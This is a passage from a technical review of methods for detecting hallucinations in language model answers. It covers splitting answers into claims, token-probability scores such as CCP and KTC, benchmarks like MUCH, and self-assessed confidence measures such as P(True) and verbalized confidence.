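|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 3.3 |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 2.9 |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 3.8 |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 4.6 |

VeriScore's claims are very reliable, but it misses 44% of the checkable details, and no later step can recover them. DnD misses the fewest, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the answer. Claimify best balances reliability and coverage, although the comparison slightly favors it because the coverage figures exclude sentences it rejected as ambiguous. GPT-4o did both the splitting and most of the judging. When the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on whether a claim followed from the answer, they disagreed with five.

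Missing context remained a problem for every method. Metropolitansky and Larson searched for evidence on each claim twice, with and without the missing context. For about 19% of Claimify's claims and 22% of the other methods' claims, the context changed the verdict or showed that the evidence supported the claim for the wrong reason.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports lower error rates for its own splitting prompt. Two of its authors checked 410 claims from only 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text.

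A newer method, *TriQua* (2026), defines a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, plus any qualifiers. The Curie sentence could become "Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize" with the qualifiers "second" and "in 1910". A fact-checker judges all of this as one claim, so the year stays with the prize it belongs to. Another newer method, FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, saves computation by extracting claims from larger chunks of text.

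### How claims go wrong

Dropping a qualifier can change a claim's meaning even if every remaining word comes from the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a man described as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. The extracted claim is that he "has been described as an architect", which a fact-checker could confirm with a page about someone who designs buildings. If the Curie sentence had the correct year, 1911, dropping "second" would produce the claim that she won her Nobel Prize in 1911, which wrongly implies that she won only one.

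*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) collected similar errors from texts that a fact-checker judged correctly whole but incorrectly once split. One text said that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine as a COVID drug. The splitter reduced its central point to "Other countries have proved something".

Exact duplicate claims are easy to delete and rare, making up 0.6% of the roughly 74,000 claims that Metropolitansky and Larson extracted. Reworded duplicates are harder to find. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie's birthplace is Warsaw" are the same claim, but a detector that computes the share of true claims would count it twice. An entailment model can find such pairs by testing whether each claim implies the other. Gunjal and Durrett used this test to compare rewriting methods.

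For a hallucination detector, the most harmful splitting error is a claim that the answer never made. Hu and colleagues found a false text that named Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal as founders of the World Bank. The splitter turned it into claims that the two men did *not* found the bank, which are true, so a detector would pass them and leave the falsehood in the answer. The same would happen if a splitter changed Curie's 1910 to 1911. Comparing each claim with the original sentence should catch such changes, but it requires another model call.

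Finally, some claims can't be checked, or aren't worth checking. FActScore's method extracted "I am an AI language model" from an answer about a Russian fighter jet. SAFE and DnD found at least one claim in more than 93% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as having none. Other claims depend on an earlier error. A biography in Min and colleagues' data wrongly said a singer had appeared on a television show, and the splitter added a second claim, that this was a TV show. Annotators marked the second claim as irrelevant because it didn't belong in the biography once the first was false.

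### When splitting makes the verdict worse

The main argument for splitting is that a few true details can hide a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how evidence for two parts of a statement can outweigh evidence against the third. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a similar error recurred when the splitter left a compound claim whole. If the verdicts on separate claims were combined by majority vote, the Curie sentence would count as true because two of its three claims are true. *CREDENCE* instead treats a statement as refuted if any part of it is refuted.

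Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting a text into claims improves the verdict on the whole text. They searched for evidence on each claim, scored the claims and combined the scores. The effect on balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts) depended on how good the fact-checking model was. On sentences from Wikipedia, splitting with FActScore's method raised a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but the much stronger *MiniCheck* (2024) model fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. On ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini fell from 65.3% to 57.9% with FActScore's claims but rose to 67.3% with VeriScore's smaller set of claims.

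They explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, with k₀ for the original text and k₁ for the simpler claims. Let e be the chance of an error from one evidence search, and E the combined chance of an error from splitting and from all the searches. The gain from splitting is then

A(k₁)(1 − E) − A(k₀)(1 − e).

Suppose e is 5% and E is 20% (invented figures). A weak checker that is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on single claims gains 7 percentage points. A strong checker, with accuracies of 85% and 90%, loses about 9 points because simpler text helps it less and the same errors still affect it.

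In another experiment, they combined up to nine sentences into one text and had GPT-4o split it into a fixed number of claims. For a single sentence, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Asking a model to review the claims and correct errors raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FActScore's claims from 57.9% to 67.0%.

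Other studies also found mixed results. *MiniCheck* reports almost no change for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions drew the model away from the main point. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a clear gain only when each claim came with its own matching evidence.

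These results apply only in part to a detector that relies on the model itself. Without evidence searches, e is zero and E includes only the splitting errors, so splitting should help more often, although the experiments did not test this. They also measured only a single verdict on the whole text, whereas a product that highlights errors inside an answer has to divide the answer somehow. For such a product, the results suggest splitting no more finely than necessary.

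### Finding the tokens behind a claim

A gray-box detector needs the probabilities of the tokens that express each claim, but a splitter writes new sentences. The detector has to match these to the original answer. For the Curie sentence, the result should look like this, with probabilities from the earlier invented example:

| Claim | Matching words in the sentence | Words with a probability below 1 |
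|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Warsaw (0.97) |
| Born in 1867 | Marie Curie was born, in 1867 | 1867 (0.90) |
| Second prize in 1910 | Marie Curie, won her second Nobel Prize in 1910 | won (0.50), 1910 (0.55) |

The first two claims share "Marie Curie was born", and all three share her name. The word "in" occurs three times, so the matching step has to pick the right one. A mistake would make no difference here, but picking the wrong copy of a repeated name or year would give the claim the wrong probability. If the splitter had written "birthplace", the matching step would have found no such word in the answer.

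Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, used OpenAI models to split answers into claims and match them to tokens. GPT-4 extracted the claims, and a matching step then looked for their words in the answer. For answers from the open model Vicuna 13B, about 5% of the claims could not be matched, because ChatGPT declined to respond or returned words that were not in the answer. The researchers left these claims out of their evaluation, but a product that did the same would let some claims through unchecked.

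Their method highlights a token from an unreliable claim only if the token does not also belong to a reliable one. If the third Curie claim were the only unreliable one, the method would highlight "won her second Nobel Prize in 1910" but not "Marie Curie".

Splitting takes considerable computation because the splitter writes out every claim in full. The Curie sentence has 16 words, but its three claims total 21 because each repeats her name. Fadeeva and colleagues report runtimes that exclude both extraction and matching, and they suggest that a much smaller model trained for splitting could replace GPT-4.

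### Cutting up the original text instead

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) avoids the matching problem by dividing the original text with fixed rules. A program reads the answer word by word and starts a new segment at each punctuation mark or stopword (a common word such as "in", "and" or "was"), but several of these in a row start only one segment. It then uses character positions to assign every token to a segment, so no segment goes unmatched.

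These rules split the Curie sentence into six segments: "Marie Curie", "was born", "in Warsaw", "in 1867", "and won her second Nobel Prize" and "in 1910". The word "won" does not start a segment because the program's English stopword list includes it, apparently as a piece of "won't". Dentan and colleagues ignore stopwords when they score a segment, so the harmless uncertainty about "won" is not counted and "in 1910" becomes the riskiest segment. This is lucky, because if the model had written "received", the verb would have counted and its segment would have scored worse than the one with the wrong year.

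Splitting the whole dataset with rules took six seconds, or 0.2% of the time the models took to write the answers. Dentan and colleagues estimate that splitting with a language model adds at least 100% to that writing time. The rules also give the same result every time, which a language model may not.

They built the program for a benchmark, also called MUCH, that tests detectors on parts of an answer. The benchmark starts with about 200 factual questions in each of four languages (English, French, Spanish and German), each with a Wikipedia page that contains the answer. Four small open-weight models answered each question twice, at different levels of randomness. For every token, the benchmark stores the scores of the 24 most likely candidates, so researchers can test new gray-box methods without running the models again.

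GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then labeled every segment as correct or incorrect, using excerpts from the Wikipedia page. Their instructions were to mark only the part that is wrong, such as "Clovis" in "The first Carolingian king was Clovis". Dentan and colleagues chose segments over single tokens because token labels can be arbitrary. If a model gives a wrong price of $1,699, it is unclear whether the dollar sign and the comma are wrong too.

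The benchmark contains the 4,873 answers, out of 6,448, in which the two models agreed on every segment. These answers have 20,751 segments in total. Two people checked 200 of the answers, and their agreement with the automatic labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.92 between the two people. Requiring the models to agree makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many longer and more ambiguous answers, which may be harder for a detector. The answers were short to begin with, averaging about 25 tokens, so the benchmark doesn't represent long biographies well.

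No one can judge a segment such as "in 1910" without the rest of the sentence, so Dentan and colleagues had to give their entailment model eight tokens of context on each side. A detector that prompts the language model to say whether a claim is true needs complete statements, so it can't use these segments as they are. The rules depend on punctuation and stopwords, and Dentan and colleagues have not tested them beyond the four languages.

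### Reading the model's judgments

A detector that questions the model also has to parse its replies. If asked whether Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910, a model might reply, "False. She won it in 1911." The detector has to extract the verdict and then turn the explanation into standalone claims, as it would with any other text. "She won it in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911", which an entailment model can compare with the original claim.

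Searching the reply for the word "true" is risky, because "It is not true that she won in 1910" contains it. It is safer to ask for the verdict in a separate, labeled field. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for splitting errors, their prompt required separate labeled fields for the reasoning, the type of error and the judgment.

Models do not always follow the answer format. Fadeeva and colleagues measured the probability that the first token of the reply was "True". If a model tends to begin with "The claim is true", this probability is close to zero even though the verdict is true. Hu and colleagues instead searched GPT-4o-mini's reply for a token such as "supported" or "unsupported" and used its probability p. The support score was p for "supported" and 1 − p for "unsupported".

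If the program found no such token, it used the probability of the whole reply as p. This fallback can reverse the verdict. For example, a reply of ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of 0.11. Under the rule as described, a claim rejected in such a reply would still get a support score of 0.89.

When a reply lacks the required format, Claimify repeats the request up to twice. SAFE and DnD have no set reply for sentences without claims, so Metropolitansky and Larson counted any output they could not parse as "no claims". That is reasonable for comparing splitting methods, but a detector that did the same would treat a formatting failure as a sentence with nothing to check. It is safer to record such replies as missing, though leaving them out of the accuracy calculation would make the detector look better than it is. If 10 of 100 replies can't be parsed and 80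 of the other 90 verdicts are right, accuracy is 89% without the missing replies and 80% with them counted as failures.

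## Scoring a claim from the alternatives the model considered

Once a detector has matched each claim to its tokens, it can compare them with the model's other candidates at each position. In the Curie sentence, "received" is a harmless alternative to "won", but "1911" contradicts "1910". GURI is trained on labeled answers to identify which candidates tend to accompany errors. Other methods need no labels because they directly estimate whether the candidates conflict.

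### Claim-conditioned probability, step by step

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model may divide its probability among several words. The words may introduce different topics, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study. They may be different ways to say the same thing, such as "art" and "painting". Or they may reflect uncertainty about the fact itself, such as "painting", "acting" and "sculpture". Only this last kind of uncertainty suggests a factual error, and their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate it.

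For each word in a claim, the detector collects the ten most probable candidates, including the word the model wrote. It puts each candidate in place of that word and asks an entailment model to compare the result with the original. If the new text implies the original, the candidate keeps the meaning. If it contradicts the original, the candidate is a rival answer. If the entailment model returns "neutral", the candidate would have started a different claim, and the detector ignores it. The score of the word is then

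CCP = (probability of candidates that keep the meaning) / (probability of candidates that keep or contradict it).

With the invented probabilities from the Curie example, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Keeps the meaning | Contradicts it | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Warsaw, 0.97 | other cities, 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1867 | 1867, 0.90 | other years, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| won | won, 0.50; received, 0.50 | none | 1.00 |
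| 1910 | 1910, 0.55 | 1911, 0.45 | 0.55 |

The confidence in a claim is the product of its words' scores. The birthplace gets 0.97, the birth year 0.90 and the prize 1.00 × 0.55 = 0.55. Multiplying the plain token probabilities would give the prize claim 0.28, which also ranks it last. If the model had been certain of the year, CCP would give the claim 1.00, but the plain product would still be only 0.50, and a detector would flag the claim because of the verb's low probability.

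The example contains no neutral candidates. Suppose that after "Marie Curie was born in" the model had given "Warsaw" a probability of 0.60, other cities a combined 0.05 and "1867" 0.35. The year is neutral because it does not contradict a birthplace, so the calculation excludes it, and "Warsaw" scores 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 0.92.

The entailment model gets only the words of the claim up to the one being scored. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave it the whole sentence up to that point, AUROC fell from 66% to 59%, because the long shared text made almost everything look like an implication. With no context, it fell to 64%. Function words such as "in" automatically score 1. The list of function words includes "won", so in practice the verb would get its 1.00 without any comparison. The language model completes any candidate that is only part of a word. Accuracy stopped improving at eight candidates,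 so ten are more than enough, but with five it fell by 2 points.

CCP can work even when the true answer is not among the candidates. If a model makes up the name of the first person on Mars and splits its probability between several names, the names contradict each other and the score is low. But like the simpler scores, CCP does not show which of two competing answers is right, and the true claim with "1911" would have received a confidence of 0.45.

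### Results on biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP in 2024 on biographies written by seven models, none of them current. FActScore's fact-checker labeled the English claims using Wikipedia. People labeled the claims in the other languages, and a claim counted as supported only if both annotators said it was. The table gives CCP's AUROC in percent, next to that of the best of four simpler scores: the product of the token probabilities, perplexity, maximum entropy, and the model's own verdict when asked whether the claim is true.

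| Model and language | CCP | Best simpler score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 66 | 60 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 66 | 61 |
| Jais 13B, English | 71 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | 58 | 54 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 64 | 63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 66 | 61 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 68 | 63 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 56 | 55 |

CCP was ahead in every row, usually by 4 to 7 points. The GPT-4 result is very weak evidence because only about 15 of its 200 labeled claims were false. GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage because OpenAI's API returned only five candidates at the time.

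CCP was not always useful for flagging false claims, even when it led in AUROC. Its average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 24% for Vicuna. That is only slightly better than flagging claims at random, since about 22% of Vicuna's claims were false. For Jais in English, average precision was 33% and 16% of claims were false, so CCP did about twice as well as random flagging.

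The automatic labels may be part of the problem, since they agreed with people on only 77% of a sample of 100 Vicuna claims. Against the human labels for this sample, CCP had an AUROC of 78%, the best simpler score 69% and FActScore itself 72%. CCP did better than FActScore even though it uses no outside source and FActScore uses Wikipedia, but the sample had only about 30 false claims, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance.

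### Weighting tokens by their effect on meaning

TokenSAR, the weighted average described earlier, uses only the words the model wrote, not the candidates. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) sets each token's weight by using a similarity model to compare the question and answer with and without that token. The weight is 1 minus the similarity. In the paper's example, the question asks for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, and the model answers "density of an object". The word "of" had a very large share of the uncertainty, although "density" alone answers the question. Across a whole dataset, most tokens had low weights, and these low-weight tokens together accounted for most of the uncertainty.

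Correcting this helped only slightly. Across four chat models and two question sets, TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 67.8%, compared with 64.4% for the length-normalized score and 67.5% for the plain sum of log-probabilities. Duan and colleagues got a much larger improvement, to 72.7%, by comparing five sampled answers with each other, a method that doesn't depend on the weights.

One reason may be that a word can be important to a sentence even when its likely alternatives mean the same thing. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie "married" Pierre Curie in 1895 and had given "wed" the same probability. Deleting the verb changes the meaning a great deal, so TokenSAR gives it a high weight and counts almost all of the uncertainty between the two words, even though choosing either would leave the claim the same. CCP would ignore this uncertainty, provided the entailment model recognizes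 the synonym.

### Contradiction from shared neighbors

CCP has to run an entailment model on up to ten candidates for every content word. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), by the team that built the MUCH benchmark, replaces that model with word statistics in a score called KTC. A program first records which tokens most often appear directly before or after each token in a large part of Wikipedia. The best versions of KTC keep only the three to six most common neighbors.

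Two tokens with the same neighbors can usually replace each other in a sentence, and KTC treats this as a sign of contradiction. For example, "499" and "699" are interchangeable in most sentences about prices, but a product has only one price. The compatibility of two candidates is 1 minus the share of neighbors they have in common. If each has four neighbors and they share three, their compatibility is 0.25. If one token is the beginning of the other, their compatibility is 1, because the model could still add the missing letters.

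Because synonyms can also take each other's place, the researchers tested the idea on 300 word pairs written by a language model. Average compatibility was 0.86 for synonyms, 0.84 for pairs such as "dog" and "animal", and 0.57 for related words that exclude each other, such as "France" and "Germany". Compatibility varied widely within this last group. It was 0.24 for pairs of months but 0.83 for pairs of animals, almost as high as for synonyms. KTC should therefore detect doubt about a date much better than doubt about a species.

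To turn these pairwise values into one score, KTC treats the 24 most probable candidates as points in a network, with stronger links between more compatible candidates. The Laplacian matrix L describes the network. Its diagonal contains the total strength of each candidate's links to the others, and the other entries are the individual strengths with a minus sign. The heat kernel exp(−τL) describes how heat placed on one candidate would spread to the others in a time τ. KTC combines it with the matrix Π, which has the candidates' probabilities on its diagonal:

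M = Π^½ exp(−τL) Π^½, divided by the sum of its diagonal.

The score is the von Neumann entropy of M, −Σ λ ln λ, summed over the eigenvalues λ of M. If all candidates contradict each other, there are no links and no heat spreads, so the eigenvalues are the candidates' probabilities and KTC equals their ordinary entropy. If all candidates are compatible, heat spreads almost evenly, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0. The entropy is also close to 0 if one candidate has nearly all the probability, regardless of the links.

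In the Curie sentence, suppose that all 24 candidates at "won" are fully compatible, that all 24 at "1910" fully contradict each other, and that only the top two at each position have any real probability. With τ = 0.3, KTC is 0.05 at "won" and 0.69 at "1910", while ordinary entropy is 0.69 at both. The improbable candidates help lower KTC at "won" because heat also spreads through them. If the list there contained only "won" and "received", KTC would be 0.65, so a short candidate list can remove most of the reduction.

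### Results on MUCH and Mu-SHROOM

In the original tests on MUCH, Dentan and colleagues found an AUROC of 77.2% for CCP, 74.6% for a version of TokenSAR that uses an entailment model, and 73.7% for plain entropy. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true segments, CCP would catch 48% of the false ones. At that threshold, if only one segment in 20 were false, about 80% of the flags would be false alarms.

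CCP also increased the time the models took to write the answers by 124%, compared with 0.3% for entropy. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of only 8% on their biographies, or 3% with a smaller entailment model. The overhead evidently depends heavily on the implementation and hardware.

The KTC study added answers from Mu-SHROOM, a shared task in which teams marked the false parts of model answers in 14 languages (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). The main test set has 698 human-labeled answers in English, French, German and Spanish, about 500 of them from Mu-SHROOM. A second set has 4,673 machine-labeled answers from MUCH. The table shows each method's best result across several settings, in percent. "Early precision" is the average precision up to a recall of 20%, which matters most for a product that flags only the most suspicious claims.

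| Score | AUROC, human labels | Early precision, human labels | AUROC, machine labels | Early precision, machine labels | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 69.1 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 93.7 | 40–163% |
| KTC | 68.0 | 78.1 | 75.2 | 93.5 | 6% |
| TokenSAR, adapted | 67.7 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 91.4 | 6–16% |
| Entropy | 67.3 | 70.4 | 73.7 | 88.8 | 3% |

CCP has the best AUROC on both sets, by a small margin. KTC has clearly higher early precision on the human labels, 78% against 69%, and it runs on a CPU, while the times for CCP and TokenSAR were measured on a GPU. KTC was at least 8.2 times faster than versions of CCP with similar accuracy, and 65 times faster if both ran without a GPU.

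KTC's lead over CCP in early precision may be inflated, because Dentan and colleagues used the same 698 answers to choose the best 8 of 30 settings for KTC. The two methods tied on the machine-labeled answers, which were not used to choose the settings. However, the researchers note that machine labels are noisier and that a few wrong labels can distort early precision. The answers in the two sets also come from different sources, so the lead may be specific to Mu-SHROOM. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since even the weakest of the eight settings reached 74% on the human labels. KTC's advantage over plain entropy is better supported, because it appears on both sets.

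Most of these methods' performance comes from the probabilities themselves. On the human-labeled set, CCP and plain entropy differed by less than 2 points of AUROC, and entropy had the better early precision. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, including CCP and TokenSAR, on whole answers by three older open models. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed considerably between tasks and models. Some scores that require different amounts of computation ranked the answers in much the same order. A developer should therefore test the scores that require little computation on the intended task before adding an entailment model.

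Successful teams in the Mu-SHROOM competition itself used other methods. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one language model mark the false passages and three others vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used outside knowledge. Their average intersection over union was 0.53, meaning that the text both the system and the annotators marked was about half of the text either marked. The competition scored marked passages instead of rankings, so these results cannot be compared with the AUROC figures above.

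### Where these scores fail

Considering the alternatives does not help if the model is confidently wrong. With a probability of 0.99 for "1910", CCP would be 0.99 and KTC about 0.06, even if "1911" had all the remaining probability. In examples from Fadeeva and colleagues, CCP gave a risk of only 0.14 to the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor and 0.19 to the claim that Stephen Hawking showed an early aptitude for science, both of which the annotators rejected. The true claim that Tiger Woods is a professional golfer got 0.28, so no threshold could flag the two rejected claims without also flagging this one.

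One error can also lead to others that the model generates with high confidence. Suppose a model names the wrong person in answer to a question and then adds that person's real birth date. MUCH counts the date as false too, because it belongs to the wrong person. But the model may assign that date a high probability once it has given the name, so the date's tokens show no uncertainty. The only uncertainty was at the name, and the detector takes it into account only if the name is part of the same claim as the date.

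Long words, numbers and names are harder to score because they consist of several tokens. In the wrong price of $1,699 from MUCH, the model's uncertainty appears only at "699", where "499" was the main alternative. KTC handles this case well. But if a tokenizer splits a surname, the Wikipedia neighbors of each fragment reflect all the words that contain it, and may have little to do with the name. CCP avoids this by completing each word, although Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that whole phrases might be a better unit. Multiplying the word scores also penalizes long claims, just as the sequence log-probability penalizes long answers. Five words with a score of 0.90 each give a confidence of 0.59, almost as low as for the claim with the wrong year, even though every word scored high.

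If the entailment model labels "1911" as neutral instead of contradictory, CCP excludes it from the calculation and "1910" scores 1.00. This error is a particular risk outside English. The entailment model in the MUCH tests was trained for English, and CCP and TokenSAR did worse in the other languages, especially Spanish. KTC does not depend on the entailment model, but CCP still overtook it in Spanish beyond a recall of 20%.

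The size of the entailment model may matter less than which labels it predicts. Fadeeva and colleagues found that a model with 22 million parameters worked as well as one with 350 million. In the KTC study, however, a model with 70 million parameters reduced CCP's AUROC on the human-labeled set to about 57%. That model's name ends in "binary", which suggests that it only separates implication from everything else. CCP must distinguish neutral from contradictory candidates to work properly, so this result is probably weak evidence about small entailment models in general.

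## Asking the model whether its answer is true

A detector can avoid the problem of synonyms by asking the model whether Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910, instead of inferring doubt from the alternatives. However, this requires an extra call to the model, and a model that lacks the fact when it writes the answer may still lack it when judging that answer.

### Reading P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question and then judge whether its answer was true. The second prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends just before the model would choose one. P(True) is the probability of "(A)" as the next token, which can be measured without generating further text.

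Some of the probability usually goes to neither option. Suppose a model gives the Curie claim 0.36 for "True", 0.24 for "False" and 0.40 for other openings, such as "The". *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) includes a normalized score, which divides the probability of "True" by the sum for "True" and "False", giving 0.60 in this example. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, also adds the probabilities of variants such as "TRUE" before dividing. Agnimo and colleagues use −ln P(True) as a risk score without this normalization.

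The 2022 experiments used models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. On five tasks, from trivia to programming, the largest model's correct answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its wrong ones, and larger models generally separated the two better. The P(True) values were poorly calibrated. With a fixed prompt, many were close to 50%, and almost every arithmetic answer got more than 50%, whether it was right or wrong. Adding 20 judged examples from the same task to the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC.

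Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was true. In their example, the question asks for the third US president, the samples are Monroe, Jefferson (twice), Adams and Washington, and the model has to judge Monroe. The list puts the right answer next to the wrong one and shows how much the model's answers vary. Seeing the samples helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on programs and written solutions to math problems.

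Training on human feedback, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, made the probabilities too extreme. In a brief test, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by dividing the model's scores by 2.5 before the softmax. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 95% to 76% without changing the AUROC.

### P(IK), the probability that the model knows

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is its predicted probability of answering a question correctly, before it has produced an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict this probability. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the opposite label. A well-trained model should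 then give this question a P(IK) of about 67%. The score can help decide whether to answer at all or look something up, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model goes on to produce.

The AUROC was 86% on new trivia questions, but a model trained only on trivia reached just 61% on filling in a missing word and 62% on school math problems. Training on four kinds of task raised the missing-word figure to 85%. P(IK) also changed when the prompt included documents, though the model had not been trained for this. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% with an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

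It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 46% for A and 41% for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 41% for A and 48% for B. These differences suggest that P(IK) does reflect a model's own knowledge, but only slightly.

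### Confidence stated in the text

Verbalized confidence needs no token probabilities, because the model writes its confidence as a number or a phrase. For most of the newest closed models, it is the only one of these scores available from a single reply.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage, using about 10,000 of its arithmetic answers. The target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. The paper compared the stated percentages with the probability of "True" from a model trained on the same answers. It measured each method's mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The stated percentages had the lower error on new problems with several correct answers (0.22 against 0.34),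 but the "True" probability had the lower error on multiplication and division (0.12 against 0.16). The trained model seemed to state only percentages that had appeared in its training data, so a figure such as "96%" was less precise than it looked.

Chatbots can state how confident they are in an answer without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of asking for this confidence in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. Lower is better. SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

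| What the prompt asks for | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, then a probability in a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess with a phrase such as "Likely" | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
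| Whether the answer is true | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |

For the last row, Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) by sampling the model's verdicts, because the API did not return probabilities. Stated confidence was better calibrated than these estimates in almost every case, and asking for four guesses reduced the calibration error on SciQ by 72%. Asking for the confidence in a second message or having the model reason step by step before answering made calibration worse.

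Tian and colleagues converted the phrases to numbers, taking the values in the table from a survey of 123 people. When they instead used the measured accuracy of the answers given with each phrase, the error on SciQ fell from 0.166 to 0.064, even though the model was choosing from the same phrases.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school math problems and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but a detector could not have used the identical scores to find any of the mistakes. With a plain prompt, GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 62.7% across eight datasets, and GPT-3's had 51.3%.

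Most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Rounding alone can hide a useful difference. Suppose a model's confidence is 88% and 91% for two false claims and 89%, 92% and 94% for three true ones, which gives an AUROC of 83%. If the model rounds to the nearest 5, four of the five claims get 90%, and the AUROC falls to 67% (counting ties as half).

Xiong and colleagues found no prompt that was best for every model and dataset. For GPT-4, presenting the answer in a new chat and asking how likely it was to be correct gave the most consistent improvement. For GPT-3.5, asking for several guesses worked best. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models (3 to 9 billion parameters) still give a figure close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when asked for their confidence as a percentage, and token entropy separates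 their right and wrong answers much better.

### BSDetector's self-reflection score

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) also found that models asked to rate an answer from 0 to 100 tended to give more than 90. Its detector, BSDetector, instead offers three lettered options: correct (1 point), incorrect (0) and not sure (0.5). A second prompt asks the model if it is "really sure" and to choose again. Both prompts ask for an explanation before the letter. The self-reflection score is the average of the two results, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A model that switches from "correct" to "incorrect" gets the same 0.5 as one that is unsure both times.

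For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this self-reflection score had an AUROC of 83% and 84% on two sets of school math problems, 66% on trivia and 51% on commonsense questions. For the older Text-Davinci-003, the score's AUROC was only 52% to 65%, and the model's mean log-probability did better on trivia, with 71% against 65%.

The full BSDetector weights self-reflection at 30% and agreement with five sampled answers at 70%. This combination raised the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo to between 77% and 95%. Chen and Mueller did not test the same detector without self-reflection, so it is unclear how much self-reflection contributes.

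### Training a model to judge answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argue that prompting alone is not enough to get well-calibrated confidence from a model. In their tests of open models, better models were not better calibrated when prompted. They therefore collected about 20,000 answers labeled correct or incorrect, and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to predict the labels.

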